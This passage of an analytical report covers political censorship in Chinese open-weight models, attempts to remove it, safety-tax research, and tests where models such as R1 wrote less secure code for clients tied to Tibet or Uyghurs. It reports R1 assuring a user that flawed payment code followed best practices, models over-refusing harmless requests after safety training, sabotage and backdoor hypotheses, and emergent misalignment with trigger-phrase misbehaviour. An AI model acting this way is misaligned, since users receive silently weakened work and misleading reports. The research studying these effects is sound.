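The same applies to two decensored copies of Qwen3.8-27B that appeared in the autumn of 2026. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes one from the company Interpretic AI, which put Pan and Xu's questions to the model in Chinese. The original censored 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions (86.7%), and the edited copy censored 4 (3.5%). Another language model graded the answers, but Interpretic does not name it or say whether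 a person checked any of the grades. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, a fair warning given what happened to R1-1776's factual accuracy. It calls its method a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code.

Besides removing the official line, the American company Nous Research trained its model to "reinforce Western values" (*Introducing Arete-27B*, 2026). Razzaq (2026), on the news site MarkTechPost, reports that this took 52.8 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). On a test of 803 prompts, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%. Because the company added political training as well as removing it, even a full set of ability scores for Arete would be hard to interpret.

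Interpretic and Nous started from the same Alibaba model. Interpretic asked it sensitive questions in Chinese and found that it censored 87% of the time. Nous used prompts covering seven categories of values and found that it gave propaganda 22% of the time. As with the 70B model, the rate depends heavily on who measures it and what they ask.

On ten programming tasks, Hirundo's modified version of Qwen3-Coder produced working programs about as often as the original.

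### Censorship that came back

Decensoring may not change a model very deeply. Rager and colleagues compared the released version of Perplexity's decensored 70B model, which stores each weight in 16 bits, with a version that uses 8 bits. Using fewer bits is a common way to make a model cheaper to run, and going down to 8 usually has little effect on its abilities. The 16-bit version answered questions about Tiananmen, but the 8-bit version left its reasoning trace empty and refused, as R1 does. In all, the 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the 16-bit version refused.

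Perplexity had this problem itself. Its public service behaved like the censored version, and one of its engineers confirmed that the service ran on 8-bit weights, while the company had tested the full-precision model. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

A likely explanation is that retraining moved most weights only a little. Eight bits can represent just 256 different values, so the computer rounds each weight to the nearest available one. Let $s$ be the gap between neighbouring values and $d$ the distance that retraining moved a weight. If $d$ is smaller than $s$, the chance that the old and new weights round to the same value is roughly

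$$P = 1 - \frac{d}{s}.$$

If retraining moved a weight by a tenth of the gap between adjacent rounded values, rounding would erase the change nine times out of ten. Otherwise the weight would jump by a full gap, so the change would survive on average across many weights but become much noisier. Rager and colleagues did not measure these distances, and the explanation may be incomplete. But the censored behaviour must still have been somewhere in the weights, because rounding cannot have taught the model a stock refusal.

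If Perplexity's retraining only masked the political behaviour, it may also have left in place any damage the political training caused.

### What equal scores can prove

R1-1776 is a censored model that Perplexity trained again. It is not $M_0$, the model that DeepSeek would have produced without the political training. Call a decensored variant $M_2$. Its score differs from the released model's by

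$$S(M_2) - S(M_1) = rC + E,$$

where $r$ is the share of the capability cost that removal repairs, and $E$ is the effect that the removal method has on the score in its own right.

Equal scores mean only that $rC + E$ is about zero. That would be true if the political training had done no harm and the retraining had no side effects, but also if the political training had lowered R1's score by three points and the retraining had repaired none of that loss. In the second case, Perplexity could still truthfully report that removing the censorship had no impact. The retraining might also have restored three points while its side effects lowered the score by three. The apparent losses on factual accuracy and Chinese mathematics are some evidence of such side effects.

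Removing political training can repair some kinds of harm more than others. If R1 had been skipping its reasoning on ordinary questions, Perplexity's 40,000 examples with full traces should have corrected much of that, and $r$ would be close to 1. The scores did not rise noticeably, which is evidence against this kind of harm in mathematics and the subjects that MMLU covers. If political training had instead overwritten skills such as algebra, training on questions about Taiwan probably wouldn't restore them, so $r$ would be close to zero.

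Microsoft's method makes it even less likely that the new training restored any skill R1 had lost. *MAI DS R1*, a page on Microsoft's cloud service, says that R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for the training examples. Training a model on its own outputs mostly teaches it to do what it already does, so this is a good way to keep the model as it is but a poor way to restore a lost skill, which those outputs would not contain.

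A rise in scores would have been more informative than no change, as long as the scores of an otherwise identical copy, retrained on the same amount of harmless material, had not also risen. None of these companies reports testing such a copy, and without that test there is no way to separate $E$ from $rC$.

Removing the political training has made it much less plausible that the political behaviour constantly interferes with the rest of the model's work. The original training could still have caused a lasting loss that removal did not reverse. The reasons to think such a loss is small come mainly from how DeepSeek trained R1 and from the experiment in which Naseh and colleagues added censored answers to a Qwen model, with very little added by R1-1776.

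Removing political training ought to raise the score on one test, Chinese SimpleQA. DeepSeek estimated that safety training lowered R1's score on it by more than six points because the model refused some of the questions. Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1 to remove refusals, producing R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1. If the refused questions were political, these models should regain most of those points, minus any they miss by answering wrongly. If the questions were about crime or weapons, retraining on political subjects should make little difference. The test is large enough to detect a six-point recovery, but the public benchmarks that Perplexity reported for R1-1776 don't include a Chinese quiz of this kind.

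The weights of R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1 are public, so anyone with enough hardware to run a 671-billion-parameter model could still run this test. It has become less convenient because hosted versions are harder to find. Artificial Analysis, which tracks companies that host models, no longer lists any that offer R1-1776, and OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page shows that MAI-DS-R1 has had no provider since 12 December 2025.

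## What research on the alignment tax predicts

Few researchers have measured the effect of political training on a model's abilities, but many have measured the effect of training it to be helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with crime. They call any resulting loss of ability an alignment tax. Political conformity training uses the same methods, so the alignment tax gives a first guess at $C$. The accuracy of that guess depends on whether learning to deflect questions about Tiananmen changes a model in the same way as learning to refuse questions about bombs.

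### The tax before reasoning models

Early work mostly found losses that were small or easy to reduce. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) discussed the worry that aligned models would be weaker than unaligned ones. The researchers put 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant in the prompt before each task, as they had not yet trained a model on human feedback. On two Python coding tests, this made small models worse but helped models with 13 and 52 billion weights.

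OpenAI then trained GPT-3 by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and a second model learns to score new answers as they would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the trained model did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation from French. Mixing in further training on the original pretraining text greatly reduced these declines, and people liked the model's answers just as much.

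In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found "severe" alignment taxes in small models. But after the same training, their 13- and 52-billion-weight models did better on tasks given with no worked examples, and equally well on tasks given with a few. They warned against extrapolating from small models to large ones. Teaching refusals could still have made the large models less capable. Each assistant was compared with a raw pretrained model, which is bad at following instructions, so gains from the helpfulness training could have hidden a loss from the harmlessness training.

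Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed a 3-billion-weight model through training. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. The best remedy they found was to average the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps more of the new behaviour and less of the old ability. On two of three benchmarks, averaging beat OpenAI's approach of repeating pretraining text, probably because the repeated text covered about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

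### Short refusals and reasoning models

Reasoning models can lose more ability, because much of it depends on writing a long trace. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason, on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. In the first set, DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the second, drawn from SafeChain, the trace discusses the request at length before the answer.

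| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals lowered the model's scores by 31 points on average and left it worse on every test than the Qwen model it came from. Testing error can't plausibly explain a drop that large. The 7-point loss from SafeChain is less certain, because the drop on each of the three tests was too small to detect reliably. Across all three tests, however, the model answered 548 of 728 questions correctly, down from 586, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

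Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one score by 8 points but lowered that of DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight distilled model by only 1. SafeChain's traces came from another of DeepSeek's distilled models, so Huang and colleagues suspect that a model loses less when the training text resembles its own. This might also explain why the paper *SafeChain* reported no loss across six reasoning benchmarks, since it too used a model from the R1 family.

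### Refusals that include reasoning

Two other projects report much smaller losses. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used R1 to write 15,000 refusals to harmful requests, each with a reasoning trace that identifies the danger. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) also used R1 to write examples, but they gave it explicit safety policies to reason about and kept only the best 1,000 of about 41,000. Both teams fine-tuned the same five models, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

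The table shows score changes in points. RealSafe-R1's average covers five tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model answers truthfully.

| Model size (billions of weights) | RealSafe-R1, average | RealSafe-R1, without TruthfulQA | RealSafe-R1, LiveCodeBench | STAR-1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 7 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| 8 | +1.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
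| 14 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| 32 | +0.7 | −1.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 |

RealSafe-R1's title promises safety "without compromising reasoning capability", which overstates the results a little. The average scores held up partly because TruthfulQA scores rose by 3 to 8 points. Without that test, the average fell by about a point or two in four of the five models. Coding scores fell at every model size, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the training had no effect. Coding scores also fell in four of STAR-1's five models and in all seven models that China Unicom retrained for safety. Coding may suffer more because safety data contains few ordinary programming problems.

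An average can hide larger differences than these. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a 4-billion-weight model that, after safety-style preference training, stayed within 5 points of its earlier score at extracting information from text but became much worse at a routing task. Alignment can also make a model's answers less varied without changing its accuracy. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that an aligned model gave the same answer ten times out of ten on 40% of questions. On those questions, methods that estimate a model's confidence by comparing its answers do no better than chance.

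The largest side effect of RealSafe-R1's training was that the models refused more harmless requests worded to look dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 8% of these requests before training and 89% afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 5% to 19%. A mathematics test would not detect this change, since none of its questions look dangerous.

### How an empty trace can do damage

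Huang and colleagues' two sets of examples differed in more than the length of their traces. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner comparison in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, a study from Tsinghua University and Huawei published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They trained four models on 1,000 safe answers to harmful prompts and 100 answers to harmless ones, and varied the reasoning in the safe answers. One version had a short trace, another ran through a fixed checklist of harms, and a third had an empty trace followed by a stock apology. R1's template answers also have an empty trace, but they state an official position instead of apologising.

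The table gives the average score on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The last column gives the share of harmful requests, including disguised ones, that the model complied with before and after training on empty traces.

| Model | Before | Short trace | Checklist | Empty trace | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 7B | 58.4 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 63% → 63% |
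| DeepSeek's distilled Llama, 8B | 47.2 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 60% → 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 60% → 1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 32B | 73.5 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 54.4 | 52% → 27% |

Empty traces lowered the two larger models' scores by 13 and 19 points, while short traces and checklists lowered them by at most 3. The smallest model lost nothing, but it also didn't learn to refuse, so its result is weak evidence of how much learning to refuse reduces scores. The 8-billion-weight model is an exception to the pattern because it lost slightly more with short traces than with empty ones.

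The reason probably lies in how supervised fine-tuning works. A reasoning model starts each reply by opening a trace, and must then either write some reasoning or close the trace at once. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that it closes the trace at once when given prompt $x$. Fine-tuning on an example with an empty trace minimises

$$L(x) = -\log p(x) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid x, \text{empty trace}).$$

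The first term shrinks as $p(x)$ rises, so every such example trains the model to close its trace immediately. The developer wants this only for forbidden prompts. But if the training set contains hardly anything else, a model that always skips its reasoning fits the examples as well as one that skips it selectively. The same weights produce $p$ for forbidden prompts and for algebra problems, and no term in the loss penalises a rise in $p$ on algebra problems.

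An example with a written trace, even a short one, replaces the first term with one that gets smaller as $p(x)$ falls, so it trains the model to start reasoning. DirectRefusal also has a short trace, but it is always the same sentence, so a model can learn to write that sentence and stop.

Skipping the reasoning trace can't explain the whole drop, though. If the Qwen model before reasoning training is a fair stand-in for s1.1-32B without a trace, skipping every trace would lower the average score from 63.4% to 40.8%. The score after DirectRefusal was 32.5%, so skipped reasoning accounts for at most 23 of the 31 points lost. Something else caused the loss of at least 8 points, perhaps overwriting or a tendency to answer ordinary questions too briefly.

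The losses in the ACL study were also uneven. The 32-billion-weight model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 but did slightly better at coding. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% at coding but lost only 2 points on MATH-500. Both falls are far too large to be due to chance. Each model may have learned to skip its reasoning on some kinds of question, in a way the developer could not easily have predicted. This is a guess, because the study does not report how many traces were skipped in each subject.

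### When the tax disappears

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of capability is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that a slight loss remains even with methods for reducing it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that the loss depends on how developers train and test the model, and that developers should measure it rather than assume it. The experiments support the second view, because small changes to the training can remove most of the tax.

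The learning rate, the $\eta$ in the earlier formulas, is one such setting. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, and that reasoning fell markedly at higher rates. RealSafe-R1 used the same rate. Huang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher, which probably explains part of the 31-point loss they found. It cannot explain all of it, because the ACL study apparently used the low rate for its empty traces too.

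The wording of the safety examples also affects the size of the tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to restate safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the restated versions. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the restated examples lowered it only to 48.7%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the tax comes mainly from training a model on text unlike its own.

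However, restating a one-sentence trace probably also makes it longer and more varied, so the experiment does not separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of missing reasoning. STAR-1's examples already had full traces, and restating those recovered only 3.4 points. Training on STAR-1 also lowered this model's score by 17 points, while STAR-1's developers found a drop of at most 3 points in their own tests. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher, a different model and a limit of 5,000 tokens per reply, so a tax measured with one setup may not hold for another.

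Adding training examples lowers accuracy more with some training methods than with others. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 lowered reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the ACL study, models trained on reasoned refusals at a low learning rate were about as accurate with 2,000 examples as with 100.

Even short refusals can be nearly free if the training can change the weights only in a limited way. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used DirectRefusal on three of DeepSeek's distilled models. Instead of adjusting every number in a weight matrix $W$ separately, their method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices:

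$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent patterns of change the training can make, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. With $r = 1$, 10,000 numbers describe the change to a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, instead of 25 million. The models became about as safe as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept nearly all their reasoning ability, with slight losses in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-weight model's coding.

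Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Refusing takes only a simple change, while reasoning depends on many independent directions in the weights. If the rank is higher than the new behaviour needs, the damage to the old ability is roughly

$$\text{damage} \propto \frac{\text{excess rank}}{\text{number of directions the old ability uses}}.$$

Ordinary fine-tuning sets no limit on the rank, and in the 14-billion-weight model it changed most layers in about 40 to 100 directions. The theory predicts less protection for simpler abilities, and LoRA did fail to protect a model's general ability to follow instructions. Other researchers disagree, and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends LoRA for such models.

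A developer can also remove the conflict between two kinds of training directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compute the gradient for safety and the gradient for reasoning at each step. Applied to political training, with $g_p = \nabla E_p$ for the political error and $g_s = \nabla E_s$ for the error on another skill, their method would replace $g_p$ whenever the two conflict:

$$g_p' = g_p - \frac{g_p \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s.$$

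The new gradient is at right angles to $g_s$, so to a first approximation the step does not change the other skill. Sun, Liu and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Like R1's mixed rewards, the method protects only the skills its training data covers, here mathematics, code and several other subjects with checkable answers.

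Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning, because the model trains on its own answers and so stays closer to what it already does. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on how far its answers to the new task have moved from the original model's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but only a moderate correlation (0.52) between forgetting and this distance. DeepSeek used both methods on R1 and has not said which one taught the model its template answers.

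### How far political training resembles safety training

Political training should reduce capability less than these experiments suggest, for several reasons. The most important is that political examples make up a smaller share of the training data. Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples after the reasoning training had finished, so there were no mathematics problems to counteract the habit of skipping reasoning. DeepSeek mixed in many reasoning problems when it trained R1. Naseh and colleagues also mixed in many, which may be why their Qwen scores hardly changed despite the empty reasoning traces.

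R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, so political training can have lowered its score there by at most 2.7 points. That is far less than the 40 points that the 32-billion-weight model in the ACL study lost on the same test because of empty-trace refusals. The limit is this tight only on tests where R1 scored close to 100%. On AIME, political training could have lowered its score by up to 20 points.

Political training also covers a narrower subject than safety training. Dangerous requests can involve chemistry, biology, medicine or computer security, and a model has to distinguish them from legitimate questions in the same fields. A question about Taiwan's status is easier to recognise and shares little with a chemistry problem, so political training should do less harm to performance in science and mathematics. Political topics overlap more with history, law and geography, so safety research may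 underestimate the harm there.

A model may also need very little training to learn to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that ten safety examples raised the share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%. Naseh and colleagues similarly got an 82% censorship rate from ten answers about Taiwan. Both results suggest that the training activates behaviour the model already has. Training on a few examples can still affect more than the intended answers. After ten DirectRefusal examples, Xie and colleagues' model answered only 52% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, down from 100%.

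The official limit on wrongful refusals gives Chinese developers a reason to correct that kind of overreaction. In the ACL study, adding just 100 harmless examples cut wrongful refusals from as much as 55% to 12% or less. The correction works best for harmless questions that resemble the added examples, so a model may still refuse ones the developer didn't anticipate, such as a request for a payroll program for Tibet.

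R1's size is weaker evidence against a large alignment tax than the early research implies. Bai and colleagues found that large models lost less, and R1 is far larger than any model in the ACL study. But among that study's reasoning models, the two largest lost the most from empty traces, partly because they had more reasoning ability to lose.

Other differences should make political training more damaging to capability. R1's template answers take the form that did the most damage in the safety experiments. When Naseh and colleagues trained versions of Qwen on more of these answers, the models also skipped their reasoning more often on science questions. A company that adds political training at the end, without including reasoning problems, would take the same risk as one that trained on Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal. The safety research supports Huawei and Zhejiang University's choice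 to include reasoning in the training examples for DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

That reasoning may be harder to write for political answers. When a model refuses to help a poisoner, its trace can include the true reason, which is that someone could die. When it gives a false answer about Tiananmen, the trace can either include the fact that the rules forbid the truth or go from real facts to a false conclusion. The reasoning is still sound in the first case, but training on the second kind of trace rewards the model for reasoning badly. A developer who doesn't want users to read about the rules in the trace has some incentive to choose the second kind.

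The analogy between safety training and political training is weakest when political training teaches a model to make false statements. Most safety data teaches a model to withhold information, and the broader training around it usually rewards accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues' model gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and RealSafe-R1's scores on that test rose at all five model sizes. Political training can instead reward false statements. Even a near-zero alignment tax from safety training would therefore not show that training a model to make false statements leaves its capabilities intact.

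Political conformity training should increase the alignment tax, but there is no good basis for saying by how much. Many official answers make contested claims about sovereignty or omit facts, so they don't teach the model anything plainly false. The official line also already appears in the model's training data through state media, so conformity training may only need to make the model give that version on certain subjects. R1 could reason about most forbidden questions once researchers had started its reasoning trace for it, which suggests that this is roughly what happened. If training did make the model give convenient answers on other subjects, it would most likely affect questions of history, law and policy, which the mathematics, science and coding tests in these studies barely cover.

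## Effects on code security and on tasks near political subjects

Ordinary benchmarks would miss a loss of capability that appears only near political subjects or only in the security of code. Security companies have tested for both at once by asking Chinese models for ordinary programs and telling them the programs are for a politically sensitive client. Some of the models wrote less secure code for those clients, but it is still unclear how much of the difference is due to political training.

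### Code for clients in Tibet

The best-known test is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company ran R1's released weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. With each task it gave R1 a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model. The plain version told R1 only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The other 120 versions added a kind of client, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

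CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each version, and another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which the company describes as an increase of almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure, but CrowdStrike did not include the rates in its report.

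CrowdStrike collected 250 responses to each version of the prompt. If the responses are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8.2 points about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence from a single altered prompt, but CrowdStrike tried 120, and about six of those should differ from the plain one at the 5% level even if R1 ignored the client. Chance differences would not be concentrated on the subjects Beijing cares about most, so the overall pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure, but readers can't check it without the rates for the other prompts.

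The scoring is less of a worry. A person scored 85 of the responses to check the automatic judge, which was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes by the judge would make a real gap harder to detect, and a false gap would appear only if the judge flagged code more readily when it mentioned Tibet.

Individual examples look worse than the averages. When CrowdStrike asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments, R1 wrote a secure version. When the request said the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, read users' data by an insecure method, and produced invalid PHP. It still assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group, with a sign-up page and an admin panel, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel.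 CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every result had severe flaws. R1's websites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

### One app for several clients

CrowdStrike had no copy of R1 without the political training, so it could not test whether that training was responsible. Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models for clients, approximated such a copy for a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, by retraining it to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) compares the original model with the retrained one. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, Schneier (2026) asked for more details of the method, and Luria replied that Hirundo had targeted only geopolitical bias and had not made the model unlearn anything about coding.

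Hirundo had both models build the same web service thousands of times. Users of the service sign up, log in and store a private secret. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs and attacks each app, so Hirundo could count working attacks instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Only the client named in the system prompt changed. Each model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral clients (either nobody in particular or a local football fan club). Hirundo also generated sets of 70 apps for the US contractor and each neutral client, with an added instruction to write secure code.

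*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* gives the rates for the original model.

| Problem | Sensitive client | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack worked | US contractor, 70% | Chinese contractor, 59% |
| Any user could read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong group, nearly half | Neutral, about a third |
| At least one attack worked, despite the security instruction | US contractor, 74% | Neutral, 59% |

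Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that none of these gaps is due to chance, but the margin is small. Both gaps in successful attacks are a little over two standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in 40. Hirundo also had many gaps to choose from. Four kinds of client and two kinds of problem allow 12 comparisons, even without the security instruction, and the gaps in the table use different comparison groups. The 11-point gap between the two contractors does not show whether Qwen3-Coder did worse for the American one or better for the Chinese one.

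The choice of task matters more. Hirundo first tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. That is a reasonable way to find something worth studying, but the average gap across ordinary programming tasks is probably smaller, perhaps much smaller.

After the retraining, none of the three gaps was significant. Censored or biased answers on Hirundo's own 500-question political benchmark fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. About as many of the model's apps were exploitable as before on the ten other programming tasks where it still wrote working programs. If removing the political behaviour did remove the security gap, that would be the best evidence so far that the two have a common cause.

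The experiment is too small to establish that. The gap between the contractors has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the change in that gap after retraining has a standard error of about 6.9 points. Even if the gap fell from 11 points to zero, the change would be only 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in nine. The retrained model also had a significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral client, which Hirundo interprets as a shift from responding to the client's country to responding to its type of organisation.

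Luria writes that the study "proves the vulnerability is in the weights". Hirundo ran the model itself, so a real gap would have to come from the weights. But pretraining also shapes the weights, so this does not show that political training caused the gap. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

### Do other models do the same?

Booz Allen, a consulting firm with a large US government business, tested four Chinese models and one American model in 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, found that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the client was a US federal agency than when no client was named. One of them, which Luria identifies as Qwen3-Coder, produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not get worse.

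The 130% figure calls for caution because the models refused so often that the firm could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. That averages fewer than eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 client descriptions. The firm also counted vulnerabilities, whereas Hirundo counted apps that an attacker could break into. Hirundo tested a similar client with far more repeats and found an increase of 19%.

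There is little evidence on non-Chinese models. CrowdStrike tested two open models from Western companies but published only their results for prompts without political details. It warns that other models could have similar biases with their own trigger words. Hirundo tested no other model. So the claim that only Chinese models behave this way rests mainly on tests of one version of Claude.

CrowdStrike, Hirundo and Booz Allen all sell security services, and Hirundo also publishes the retrained model that its study recommends. Each therefore had a reason to emphasise the largest gap it found, though the findings may still be correct. Independent researchers have not yet repeated the tests.

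### Why the code might get worse

Deliberate sabotage, the most alarming explanation, has the least support. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Booz Allen found exploitable flaws but no backdoors, and Hirundo says it cannot tell from its study whether anyone intended the gap. Some of R1's failures were also too obvious to be effective sabotage. It openly refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, and it wrote a program in invalid PHP, which fails as soon as someone runs it. The tests can't rule out intent, because a saboteur might want a small average effect that is hard to detect, but the results can be explained without it.

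CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on other tasks. Betley and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice and praised AI rule over humans in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular phrase, and the model behaved badly only when it saw that phrase.

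The reverse may have happened in R1. Training it to give hostile answers about Falun Gong might have taught it to associate the name with bad things, and so with bad behaviour, including bad code. This is plausible, but no one has tested it directly. Naseh and colleagues could have tested it with the Qwen models they trained to censor questions about Taiwan, but they measured only the models' performance in mathematics and science.

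One of CrowdStrike's findings fits this explanation poorly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 often had larger security gaps than R1, although it showed much less political conformity, and hardly any by the strictest count. If hostile political training caused the insecure code, the less censored model should usually have the smaller gap.

Ordinary associations in the training data could explain some of the results without any political training. Code for a bank is usually more careful than code for a volunteer group's website, and a model that imitates both will reproduce that difference. Hirundo compared a Hong Kong democracy group with a football club or no client, so politics was not the only difference. A democracy group in a country that China has no dispute with would have been a better control. Ordinary associations could also explain the gap that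 remained after Hirundo's retraining. The two defence contractors are better matched, so the gap between them is harder to explain this way.

A model might also write worse code because it is close to refusing. In its reasoning trace for one Falun Gong request, R1 wrote that helping "might be against policies" before it turned to the technical work. MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese model, cited a rule against military work in its trace, then wrote the missile-telemetry code. Booz Allen found that the program relied on six libraries that did not exist. If being close to refusal were the main cause, the models that refuse most should also write the worst code. Kimi K2.5 is a counterexample. It refused 32% of China-related tasks for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, yet its code for a US agency was no less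 secure than usual.

Political training probably contributes, because R1 reacted most to the names that such training targets, and because the gaps Hirundo reported seem to have shrunk along with the model's political bias. How much it contributes is unknown, and the cause may differ between models.

### Harmless questions near sensitive subjects

If political training interfered with everything near a forbidden subject, it should worsen answers to ordinary factual questions as well as code. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each country, on topics ranging from cuisine and geography to surveillance and dissent. Claude scored each answer from 0 (kept to the question) to 3 (barely mentioned the country and resembled official rhetoric). In the English test, just under a tenth of the answers scored 2 or 3, and about two thirds of those abandoned the question completely.

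These failures were confined to subjects close to politics. Except on questions about Taiwan, the models answered questions about history and education as clearly as those about food and geography. But on political opposition, Kimi gave failing answers for 69% of countries and DeepSeek for 19%. Differences between languages were also large. The table shows how often each model gave a failing answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

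| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM-5 answers most of these questions in English, so it evidently has the necessary knowledge. A model can have less knowledge in one language than in another, but that would normally produce vague or mistaken answers about Kenya, not slogans about China. The change is therefore mostly in how the model responds rather than in what it has learned.

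Taiwan is the exception on harmless subjects. Across all 40 topics, Qwen's answers about it failed 97.5% of the time, DeepSeek's 90%, Kimi's 87.5% and GLM's 50%. Some of those answers described the food or the landscape after a statement about sovereignty. CEIAS scored only whether Chinese official content intruded, not accuracy, so a failing score does not mean the facts were missing or wrong. CEIAS also asked each question once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter. Companies that host a model there may add their own instructions, so the results may reflect those instructions as well as the weights.

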